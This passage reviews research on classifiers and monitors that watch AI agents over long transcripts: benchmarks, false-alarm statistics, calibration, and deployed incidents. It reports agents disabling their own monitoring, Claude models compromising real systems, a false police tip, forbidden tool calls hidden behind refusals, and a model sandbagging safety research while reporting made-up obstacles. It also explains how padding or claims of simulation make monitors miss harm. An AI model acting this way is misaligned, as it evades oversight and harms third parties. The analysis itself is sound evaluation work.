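Adding the first pair of inequalities gives a + b + a′ + b′ > 2T, but adding the second pair gives a + b + a′ + b′ ≤ 2T, which is a contradiction. Taking the highest score also fails, because the correct sessions pass only if all four steps score at or below T, and then every session passes. The classifier needs information about which file is open when it scores the second step.

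In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four guard models on this general kind of harm. They wrote 2,653 tasks for agents that operate a computer. Each task has a harmful goal, such as destroying data or copying it without permission, split into steps that look like routine technical work. They gave each guard model the first step alone, then the first two steps together, and so on up to the complete task. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model flagged.

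| Guard model | First step | First two | First three | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1 | 11.6 | 22.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 16.2 |

Detection rose steadily as the models saw more of each task, so they made some use of the steps in combination, but even the best model missed nearly three quarters of the complete tasks. Task length can't explain these misses, because more than half of the tasks have three steps or fewer.

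The guards read only the steps of the task, not what an agent did with them, so the test shows how well a guard can screen such a task in advance. A guard that reads the agent's actual commands and their results would have more evidence but far more text to read. Feng and colleagues used a prompted model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge complete runs, but they gave it the harmful goal beforehand, so its verdicts can't serve as a comparison.

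The test also included no harmless tasks, so we can't tell whether Llama Guard 3 is better than Qwen3Guard at recognising harmful tasks or just flags technical instructions more often. Some of the increase from one step to several could also come from classifiers flagging longer instructions more often, regardless of content.

Feng and colleagues blame the guards' training data, because the three Qwen3Guard models did almost equally well on complete tasks. If the problem were capacity, the model with 8 billion parameters should beat the one with 0.6 billion. All three learned from the same data, and if it contains hardly any harm spread over several steps, a larger model has no more opportunity to learn about such harm than a small one.

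This is plausible, but equal scores would also result if the written steps didn't contain enough information to reveal the goal, or if the tasks fell outside the rules all three models share. Llama Guard 3 found more of the tasks with the same 8 billion parameters as the largest Qwen3Guard, which suggests that the steps contained some of that information. The direct test would be to retrain one of the models on such tasks and include harmless tasks when measuring the result.

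### ATBench and complete transcripts

ATBench concerns the agent's behaviour over a whole run. To make a transcript, Li and colleagues first chose where the risk comes from, what the agent does wrong and what harm results. A language model then planned a scenario around these choices, and other programs generated the user's request, the tool calls, the tool results and the agent's replies. The transcripts are short, averaging just under 4,000 tokens.

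Each scenario has a safe and an unsafe version. Some safe versions still contain the risk, such as planted instructions in a tool result, but the agent ignores it or checks before acting. A classifier that reacts to harmful text will flag these transcripts, even though the agent behaved well.

In some of the transcripts, the risk is delayed. The first part of the run creates something the agent can reuse, such as a permission or an identifier, and the unsafe action in the second part depends on it.

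The table compares several classifiers, with all figures in percent. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, and those for ShieldAgent and Llama Guard 4 are approximate.

| Classifier | Type | Accuracy | Unsafe recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 76.4 | 71 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 73.7 | 87 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | General | 66.8 | 70 | 37 |
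| Qwen3-4B | General | 52.6 | 6 | 2 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent guard | 64.0 | 89 | 61 |
| ShieldAgent | Agent guard | 62.5 | 81 | 57 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Chat guard | 58.1 | 31 | 16 |
| Qwen3Guard | Chat guard | 51.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

Li and colleagues rank the models by F1, which puts GPT-5.4 first with 76.7. Flagging every transcript would score 66.4, so accuracy is a better guide here, and Gemini 3 Flash has the highest accuracy. The large general models were the most accurate, and the guards made for agents did better than the chat guards. But Qwen3-4B, the small general model on which this version of AgentDoG is based, missed 94% of unsafe transcripts.

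The chat guards, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, also used their standard instructions, which call for a verdict on the last message only, while the general models received instructions to look for unsafe actions anywhere in the transcript. If an agent does something unsafe in the middle of a run and ends with a polite report, "safe" may be the correct verdict on that last message. The guards' very low recall is therefore poor evidence about how well they can read tool calls.

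An agent's last message can be misleading about what it did. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models with requests for restricted records in simulated settings such as pharmaceutical research and finance. All six sometimes refused in their final message after making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check whether each action was authorised. The study tested agents, not classifiers, but a classifier that read only those final messages would have seen only refusals.

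The best classifiers did well on delayed risks. GPT-5.4 got 96% of them right and AgentDoG 98%, compared with 85% and 88% of unsafe transcripts overall. Llama Guard 4 got only 10% right, compared with 34% overall. This group apparently contains only unsafe transcripts, since Qwen3Guard, which labels almost everything safe, got none right. That makes it easier for classifiers that flag a lot to score high. The delay is also short in a transcript of a few thousand tokens, so these results don't show that a classifier would still connect two steps separated by hundreds of others.

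### Which step was wrong?

In one ATBench transcript, a user asks an agent to record a positive test result for a patient and says the laboratory has confirmed it. The agent enters the result. The software accepts the entry but reports that it is unverified and that an earlier laboratory result was negative. The transcript ends there and is labeled "unsafe".

One reader might blame the agent for entering the result without checking it. Another might find that step reasonable, given what the user had said, and blame the agent for ending the run without reacting to the warning. Both would label the transcript unsafe, but because of different steps. A third might label it safe because the agent did what the user asked.

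A label for a whole transcript means only that something in it was unacceptable under the test's rules. ATBench labels only whole transcripts, and *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), which extends it to two widely used agent systems, does the same. These labels can stay the same even when people disagree about which step was unacceptable. But they can't show whether a classifier flagged a transcript for the right reason, or whether it could have done so in time to prevent the harm.

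The human checks on ATBench suggest that people find it easier to accept a safe or unsafe label than to explain it. Five team members changed that label on only 5 of 1,000 transcripts, but they corrected the stated source, type of failure or harm in 129 of the unsafe ones. They started from existing labels, though, and people who judged the transcripts from scratch might disagree more often about which are safe.

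Three other people then labelled 50 unsafe transcripts. They matched the final labels 85% of the time on both the source of the risk and the resulting harm, but only 67% on the type of failure by the agent. GPT-5.4 was right about the source in 34% of unsafe transcripts and about the type of failure in 13.5%. Unclear categories explain some of these errors, but they can't explain most of them, because people did so much better. GPT-5.4 often recognised that a transcript was unsafe without identifying why.

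In *TraceSafe*, the faulty step is known exactly because a program inserted the fault. This precision is possible only when a single step contains the fault. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guard that evaluates each proposed tool call together with everything before it, so a step's label can depend on earlier steps. Someone must still decide at which step a series of harmless actions becomes unacceptable. *PASTABench* (2026), a set of 1,139 agent transcripts, marks points in time and the best window for intervening. A window seems to suit harm that builds gradually better, because two people can disagree about the exact step and still agree that an alarm came early enough.

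Disagreement can also come from differences in the labeling rules. According to *TRACE* (2026), many tests of tool use check whether a call obeys explicit constraints, while *TRACE*'s labels cover a broader range of risks, including an agent's gradual drift from what the user intended. The same transcript could be correctly labeled safe under one standard and unsafe under the other.

Sometimes every step is acceptable, and the problem is something the agent failed to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guard models and their tests mainly check whether the agent is performing a forbidden action. An agent that switches off an alarm for maintenance and never switches it back on may take only permitted actions. A classifier can detect the omission only if it has information about what the agent was required to do and when the task ended.

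The transcript may not contain the information a classifier needs. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt real incidents and ran five models through them. In 94 of the 118 sessions in which a harmful step had a known cause, either the task called for that step or the agent never saw the hazard. If the hazard never appeared in anything the agent read, a classifier that reads only the transcript has no evidence of it either.

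## How should reliability on long transcripts be measured?

Developers should test a classifier on data from sources it never saw in training, and count its errors per transcript at the threshold the operator will use. Many published tests do neither, so their results can be badly misleading. A false positive rate of only 1% per step could cause false alarms in 87% of harmless 200-step transcripts.

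### Why a random split is too easy

Developers usually train a classifier on a random part of a labelled collection and measure its accuracy on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this several times with a different split each time. With both methods, any quirk of the collection turns up in both the training data and the test data. If all the harmless examples are old office e-mails, for instance, the classifier can score well by recognising the layout of an e-mail, and the test won't reveal the problem.

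Leave-one-dataset-out testing is stricter than standard cross-validation. The developer trains on all but one of several datasets, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method to activation probes that detect malicious prompts, including harmful requests and instructions planted in e-mails or tool results. It used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation but only 0.912 on datasets it had not seen, a drop of 8.4 points. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

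Leaving a dataset out of training hurt performance much more on some datasets than on others. On a set of harmless office e-mails, the false positive rate was 0.8% when the probe had trained on other e-mails from the set and 17.4% when it hadn't. Accuracy on another dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, while on a third it barely changed. When Fomin left out a dataset of tool calls with planted instructions, the Llama probe still caught 98.9% of them, but a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

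To find out what such classifiers rely on, Fomin split the activations into features that each ideally stand for one concept, and trained a classifier on those. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in the full classifier, and wⱼ(−i) its weight after retraining without dataset i. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ(−i) / wⱼ

A feature that is useful on all the data has a retention near 1. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5, so their usefulness depended on a particular dataset. That percentage depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

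Removing all of these shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the drop. Other features evidently carry the same information. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so identifying one of them reveals the label. The problem also affects datasets that contain both kinds, where the average gap was 12.5 points.

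Some of the 8.4 points may also come from how the AUROC was calculated. It pools scores from 17 separately trained probes (Fomin merged two of the datasets). If some probes generally give higher scores than others, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. But these differences would also be a problem for an operator using one fixed threshold.

Fomin tested on unfamiliar sources but not on unfamiliar lengths. A developer of an agent classifier could hold out a whole benchmark for testing, as Jiao and Anderson did with their probe, and could also train on short sessions and test on long ones.

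A 2026 competition showed an even larger drop. PAN, a yearly series of shared tasks in text analysis, had teams label the written reasoning of AI models as safe or unsafe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports macro-F1 scores for several methods on the final test and on validation data that resembled the training data.

| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
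| Logistic regression on word statistics | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

The language model's test score of 0.448 is about what random guessing would get. The training examples averaged 40 to 56 steps in one language, while the test examples averaged five steps in more than 15 languages. Because the inputs got shorter and the language also changed, the result is evidence about distribution shift in general, not about how the model handles longer inputs.

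The two best methods in validation were also the two best on the test, so the figures don't support Condrey's conclusion that better validation scores went with worse test scores. Validation still helped to choose a method, but it gave almost no idea of how well that method would work. In a related task, telling human from AI writing, Condrey found that some features had disappeared from the test data. For example, a marker that one AI model puts before its final answer occurred in 93.6% of the training examples and in none of the test examples.

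### Flip rate

A classifier flips when it gives different verdicts on two versions of an input that deserve the same label. The flip rate is the share of such pairs on which this happens:

flip rate = pairs with different verdicts / all pairs

Measuring the flip rate takes little work because nobody has to label the inputs. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) measured it for three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models with safety instructions. They attached five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests, as chatbots do when they look up information before answering. The passages were harmless and the requests stayed the same, so the verdicts should not have changed.

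When the classifiers judged requests, they flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of these flips went from right to wrong. When they judged replies, they flipped in 8.4% of cases. The replies had no labels, so the team checked 150 of those flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong.

The direction of the flips matters as much as their number. For harmful requests,

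change in recall = share of flips from wrong to right − share of flips from right to wrong

where both shares are out of all requests. Llama Guard 3 flipped about as often with one passage as with ten. But with one passage, about half of its flips went from right to wrong, so they nearly cancelled out. With ten passages, three quarters did, and recall fell. The flip rate alone would have missed this.

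She and colleagues also tried 1,569 harmless requests. The classifiers changed their verdicts about as often, in roughly 14% of cases, but only a third of the changes were from right to wrong. The passages evidently pushed verdicts towards "safe" in both groups, much as long filler did in the padding tests. The harmless requests came from benchmarks full of innocent questions that sound dangerous, so there were many false alarms to correct, and the benefit would be smaller on ordinary questions.

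A classifier that labels everything safe has a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate does not prove accuracy. The measure is most useful on unlabelled real transcripts. A developer could classify each session twice, once in full and once without some irrelevant steps, and count the disagreements. Running the same input twice shows how many of these disagreements are due to randomness in the classifier's answers.

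### Padded, generated and real transcripts

A padding test is the best way to find out whether extra harmless text changes a verdict, because everything else stays the same. With a control such as Chen and colleagues' repeated samples, it can also separate the effect of dilution from that of length. But the harmful passage has no connection to the text around it, so a padding test can't measure how well a classifier detects harm that depends on earlier steps.

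Generated transcripts can contain such connections. To build *PASTABench*, the team had the language model DeepSeek-R1 simulate both an agent and its surroundings. They told the agent to put efficiency before safety, and had the simulated surroundings report physical changes without warning of any hazard. They then discarded transcripts with invented tool use and checked the labels and the point where the risk appeared. Marking that point lets a test measure whether an alarm comes early enough to help. However, an agent that acts carelessly because of its instructions may not resemble one that makes an honest mistake. One model also wrote all the transcripts, so a classifier trained on some of them could learn patterns specific to that model, a weakness that random splits share.

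Real transcripts are the only sound basis for a false positive rate, but known cases of harm among them are scarce. Anthropic's tests of auto mode, in which classifiers approve or block Claude Code's actions in place of the user, illustrate both points. gu-log (2026) reports these results for the full system:

| Test data | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% flagged wrongly |
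| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Generated attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The system missed real cases three times as often as generated ones. With 52 real cases, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate runs from roughly 8% to 30%, so the rate is probably higher than the 5.7% for generated cases, but how much higher is unclear. The two sets also contain different kinds of harm. The real incidents Anthropic describes include trying to alter a production database and deleting remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. A misread instruction may well be harder to detect than an attempt to send data to an outsider, whether the case is real or generated.

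A developer therefore needs ordinary real sessions to measure the false positive rate. Measuring recall requires generated harmful transcripts, along with any available real incidents. The developer also needs to pad these harmful cases to several lengths to measure how recall changes as sessions grow.

### From steps to whole transcripts

Suppose a classifier checks every step of a harmless transcript and flags each one with probability p. If the steps are independent, the chance that it flags none of n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. The transcript alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm, is therefore

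1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The table applies the formula to 200 steps and to the median (25 tool calls) and 99th-percentile (1,438 tool calls) lengths of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged.

| False positive rate per step | 25 steps | 200 steps | 1,438 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.4% | 10% | 55% | 99.7% |
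| 0.1% | 2.5% | 18% | 76% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 13% |

The second row uses the rate from Anthropic's tests. If that system checked every call and the calls were independent, it would interrupt more than half of harmless 200-call sessions.

Real steps are not independent. Gao gives bounds that hold however the steps depend on each other:

p ≤ transcript alarm rate ≤ min(1, n·p)

Suppose a classifier raises a false alarm on a fraction p of steps, and each transcript has n steps. The share of transcripts with at least one false alarm equals p if every transcript has a false alarm at either every step or none. It equals n·p if no transcript has more than one. When p is 1% and n is 200, n·p exceeds 100%, so the share can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, and the error rate per step barely constrains the error rate per transcript.

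False alarms on steps probably cluster, as they do with token scores. If one session in ten is about network security, and the classifier flags 10% of the steps in those sessions and none elsewhere, the average is still 1% per step. But only about 10% of 200-step transcripts would contain a false alarm, with about 20 in each, whereas 87% would contain at least one if false alarms were independent. The only way to know the true rate per transcript is to run the classifier on complete harmless transcripts and count how many it flags.

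A developer can use the upper bound to choose a cautious threshold. To keep false alarms to at most 1% of 200-step transcripts, a false-alarm rate of 0.005% per step is low enough, however false alarms at different steps are related, because 200 × 0.005% = 1%.

Repeated checks also inflate recall. A classifier that flagged 1% of steps at random would raise an alarm in 87% of harmful 200-step transcripts too, and a careless evaluator would count these alarms as detections. To avoid this, a developer can count only alarms about the harmful step itself, or compare recall with the alarm rate on harmless transcripts of the same length.

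### Setting the threshold on whole transcripts

The developer can avoid dependence by calibrating the threshold on whole transcripts. The classifier scores every step in a set of harmless transcripts, and the developer records the highest score in each. With 99 such transcripts and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score counting from the lowest. A new harmless transcript of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

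*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of calibration on conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a chatbot. Llama Guard scored the conversation after each turn. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits, but the share of harmful conversations detected never reached 80%. With a guard model fine-tuned for the other dataset in the study, detection came close to 100%. Calibration controls a classifier's false alarm rate, but it can't make the scores more informative.

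*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calibrated on the highest score in each transcript to predict whether an agent would fail its task. The false alarm limit was 10%, and average rates on new runs from four benchmarks were between about 7% and 13%. Chance could explain much of that spread, because the method keeps the rate within the limit only on average over many possible calibration sets. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since the calibration and test runs came from the same benchmarks and largely the same tasks.

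A limit on the overall false-alarm rate can hide failures on long sessions. If one session in ten is very long, and the classifier raises a false alarm on all of those and none of the others, it meets a 10% limit but is useless on long sessions. If sessions then become longer, the overall rate will rise. Schirmer and colleagues also note that scores may change systematically with the number of steps, which a single threshold does not account for. Reporting false alarms separately for each range of lengths would reveal both problems.

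### High AUROC, no detections

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that produce far more false alarms than an operator could accept. This helps explain how the mean-pooled probe in Gao's AgentDojo test reached an AUROC of 0.922 but, at the 5% false-alarm limit, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out planted instructions.

At the 10% limit on false alarms, Gao's main probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. A version that also used the visible text flagged 15, or 20.0%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the main probe runs from 10.6% to 29.3%, so its true rate was probably above the limit but may not have been close to double it.

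Part of the contrast arises because the AUROC compares individual runs, while the detection and false alarm rates treat ten attempts at the same task as one case. Any of the ten can raise a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher. With a 5% false alarm limit, a classifier that read only the visible text caught 5 of 14 harmful cases when Gao counted one attempt per case, but 2 of 38 when Gao counted all ten. An operator whose agents attempt each task only once would need a separate calibration.

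The cases also came from several simulated workplaces, and the average didn't show the differences between them. At the 5% limit, the text classifier's false positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% in the tasks that used the chat program Slack. All its correct alarms also came from those tasks.

Probes were more useful in two of Gao's other tests. The best classifier for recognising high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them at the 5% limit. In a test of predicting refusals, Gao changed the training to focus on low false positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing the classifier with the higher AUROC would therefore have meant choosing the one that performed worse at that limit. However, the same change made detection worse at the 5% limit, and Gao had already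 seen the test results and calls this exploratory.

### Why 59 harmless transcripts?

A threshold may look safe only because the developer tested it on too few transcripts. Suppose the developer sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless transcripts, so that none of them triggers an alarm. How large must m be for the developer to be 95% confident that the true false alarm rate is at most 5%?

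Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless transcripts exceed. The developer's threshold is too low only if it falls below t, which requires all m transcripts to have scored below t. The chance of that is 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 5%:

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 59. Stricter limits require many more transcripts.

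| Limit on false alarms | Harmless transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With only these minimum numbers of transcripts, the developer has to use the highest score as the threshold, which may be too high to catch much. With more transcripts, the developer can choose a lower threshold with the same confidence. Gao's 100 harmless cases for AgentDojo were enough to set the threshold at the second-highest score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit.

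The transcripts have to be independent, so 59 steps from one session or 59 attempts at the same task don't qualify. They also have to resemble the transcripts the classifier will process in use. Gao's overshoot on AgentDojo happened even though there were enough cases. No sample size protects against such a mismatch, so an operator also needs to check live traffic.

Another of Gao's tests, with agents that use a web-based business program, had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. That was too few even for a 10% limit, so the rule set no threshold and the classifier raised no alarms. A report that gave only the false positive rate would have listed it as zero.

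Gao draws only limited conclusions from these small samples. Gao had set a minimum of 40 harmful cases before the AgentDojo test, but it produced only 38. Catching none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Both agent tests also used the same 7-billion-parameter model and probes on a single layer. The results are good evidence that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a working alarm, but not that probes fail in general.

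### When harm is rare

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls as harm becomes rarer. Let b be the base rate of harmful transcripts, r the recall and f the false positive rate, both measured per transcript. Then

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier has 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. Among a million transcripts, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 80 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 7% of its roughly 1,080 flags are correct.

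| Harmful transcripts | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% |

Whether 7% precision is good enough depends on what happens when the classifier flags a session. A team that reviews flagged sessions after they end would read 13 or 14 for each harmful one it finds, which may be a reasonable use of its time. If a flag stops the agent, the classifier interrupts 12 or 13 harmless sessions for each harmful one.

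For half of the alarms to be correct at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.008%. By the same reasoning as for the 5% limit, certifying a rate that low would take about 37,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms. Few published tests of agent classifiers use nearly that many.

Confusing the rate per step with the rate per transcript makes the estimate much worse. If the 0.1% in the example were the rate per step, and each transcript had 200 independent steps, the classifier would flag 18% of harmless transcripts. Fewer than one in 2,000 of the transcripts it flagged would be harmful.

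A base rate of one in 10,000 is plausible. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI's classifier for its own coding agents processed tens of millions of sessions in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity in real conversations. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions. The true base rate depends on the definition of harm, and it could be higher because the classifier may have missed cases, or lower because some alerts may have been false.

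Benchmarks often contain about as many harmful transcripts as harmless ones, so their precision and F1 scores don't carry over to live traffic.

### What an evaluation should report

An operator deciding whether to rely on a classifier for agent transcripts needs the following:

- The sources of the training data and test data, with results on at least one source that the developer kept out of training.
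- Recall and the transcript alarm rate for each range of lengths, up to the longest sessions the operator expects. Recall should come from the same harmful cases at every length.
- The threshold, the data the developer used to set it, and the false alarm rate it produced on separate transcripts.
- The number of independent harmful and harmless transcripts, with confidence intervals.
- How often the alarm concerned the step that was actually harmful, and how many steps late it came.
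- The share of inputs on which the classifier gave no readable verdict, separate from its wrong verdicts.
- The expected number of alarms per 1,000 sessions and the share that would be correct, for a range of plausible base rates.
- The exact instructions, if it is a prompted classifier. When Fomin gave the same model four differently worded prompts, its detection of planted instructions ranged from 11% to 93%. The wording that reached 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless e-mails in one dataset.

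## What do records from deployed systems show?

Published records from deployed systems confirm that classifiers miss harmful agent behaviour and raise false alarms, but they rarely show whether transcript length caused these errors. Several of the largest failures aren't evidence about classifier accuracy, because no classifier read the relevant transcripts. In some cases none was running, and in another a search skipped the transcripts that contained the incident. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, so they describe one company's systems.

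### Classifiers that were not running

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging of alarms.

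Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But they read only flagged transcripts, so the review can't be used to estimate how many harmful ones the model missed. Most of the conversations were also short, so we could learn little about agents even if we knew the miss rate.

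OpenAI has disclosed a similar gap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) mentions several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off, so the monitor still covered the agent but not the new deployment.

Sampling can have nearly the same effect as switching a classifier off. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward. This left room for the incidents it discovered in July.

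### A search that missed an incident

That month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Three Claude models had compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were doing exercises that required breaking into a practice target, and a configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet.

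The review missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic explains in a September 2026 assessment that it had relied on an AI agent to search for runs with possible internet access, and that the search overlooked the set of runs containing this incident. Staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The mistake therefore happened before any classifier could assess the incident.

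Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. This is only modest evidence of high recall, because a scan that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

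Two accounts of the false police tip don't describe how the model was monitored. A classifier may have read the transcript without flagging it, or there may have been no classifier. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip on July 18 while making up and performing example tasks on random web pages. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7.

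Even a working classifier could easily have labelled the session safe. Claude's instructions ruled out purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The message was a polite offer of information about a case. It was harmful because it was false and went to real investigators, so a classifier that checks for harmful text would be unlikely to flag it.

### Wrong verdicts on real incidents

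Anthropic also tested whether its classifiers would have caught the first three internet incidents. These transcripts are unusually useful because the harm was real and its location is known. They are also long, as each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The table covers two of the classifiers. Auto mode judges each action before the agent carries it out. The offline monitor uses a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts afterwards, then a filter to remove likely false alarms.

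| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | 66% | About 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name | 55% | About 50% during the attack |
| An internal research model broke into outside systems | 7% | No rate published |

The 1% figure arose because Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor concluded that the activity was permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Nothing else changed, so this is good evidence that the reasoning caused most of the misses.

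Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem, though. In the research model's transcript, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. The tool calls and their results triggered no flags. Anthropic thinks this may be because the calls and results don't clearly show that any harm occurred.

Auto mode's low rate on the same transcript probably has more to do with its rules. They exempt the intended activities of a hacking exercise from blocking, and this session looked unusually like an ordinary one.

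The Opus 4.7 transcript is the most informative about the effect of transcript length. The model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company, and the recorded session ended at action 2,074. The monitor still flagged about half of the actions during the attack, so a long harmless history does not always prevent it from detecting a later attack. But Anthropic published no result for the attack without that history, and the monitor might have flagged more of the actions in a shorter transcript.

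Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, because the opening instructions describe an offensive exercise. When they scored only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns, including many from before the model reached the internet. The classifiers evidently recognised hacking in general, as intended, but this doesn't show that they could tell an authorised exercise from an attack on a real company. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much.

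OpenAI has reported a different kind of miss. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI post about an agent that abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. This difference appears only in a comparison of many sessions, so a monitor that reads a single transcript may detect nothing worse than mediocre work.

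### Fewer biology alarms

Published figures on false alarms are even harder to interpret. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the August 2026 revision, for which the company consulted experts, rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, the number of biology queries sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%.

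The 85% reduction is in all alarms, both correct and false, and we don't know how many of either classifier's alarms were false. Anthropic writes that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no miss rate.

Many of the earlier alarms were also deliberate, because Anthropic had included a safety margin of queries that were very likely harmless. Flagging them was correct under the classifier's rules, so narrowing the margin is mainly a change of policy. The figure also covers all of Anthropic's products together, so it can't show whether false alarms fell as much in long coding sessions as in short health questions. Auto mode wrongly flagged 0.4% of real tool calls. That figure is closer to what a developer of coding agents needs, but it is an error rate per call, not per session.

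### How well does Anthropic's offline monitoring work?

The best figures on length come from Anthropic's tests of the monitoring of its own staff's agents. The *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes the monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.6 that reads the agent's latest reply and everything before it. An early version answered immediately, while a later one reasoned first. To test both on long inputs, Anthropic added harmless tokens to transcripts of known misbehaviour, including the MonitorBench firewall cases that Martin and Roger used.

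| Test | Flagged when answering at once | Flagged when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| MonitorBench, no padding | 90% | 87% |
| MonitorBench, 200,000 tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| MonitorBench, 200,000 tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
| Anthropic's own cases, 200,000 tokens before | 81% | 87% |
| Anthropic's own cases, 400,000 tokens before | 77% | 87% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

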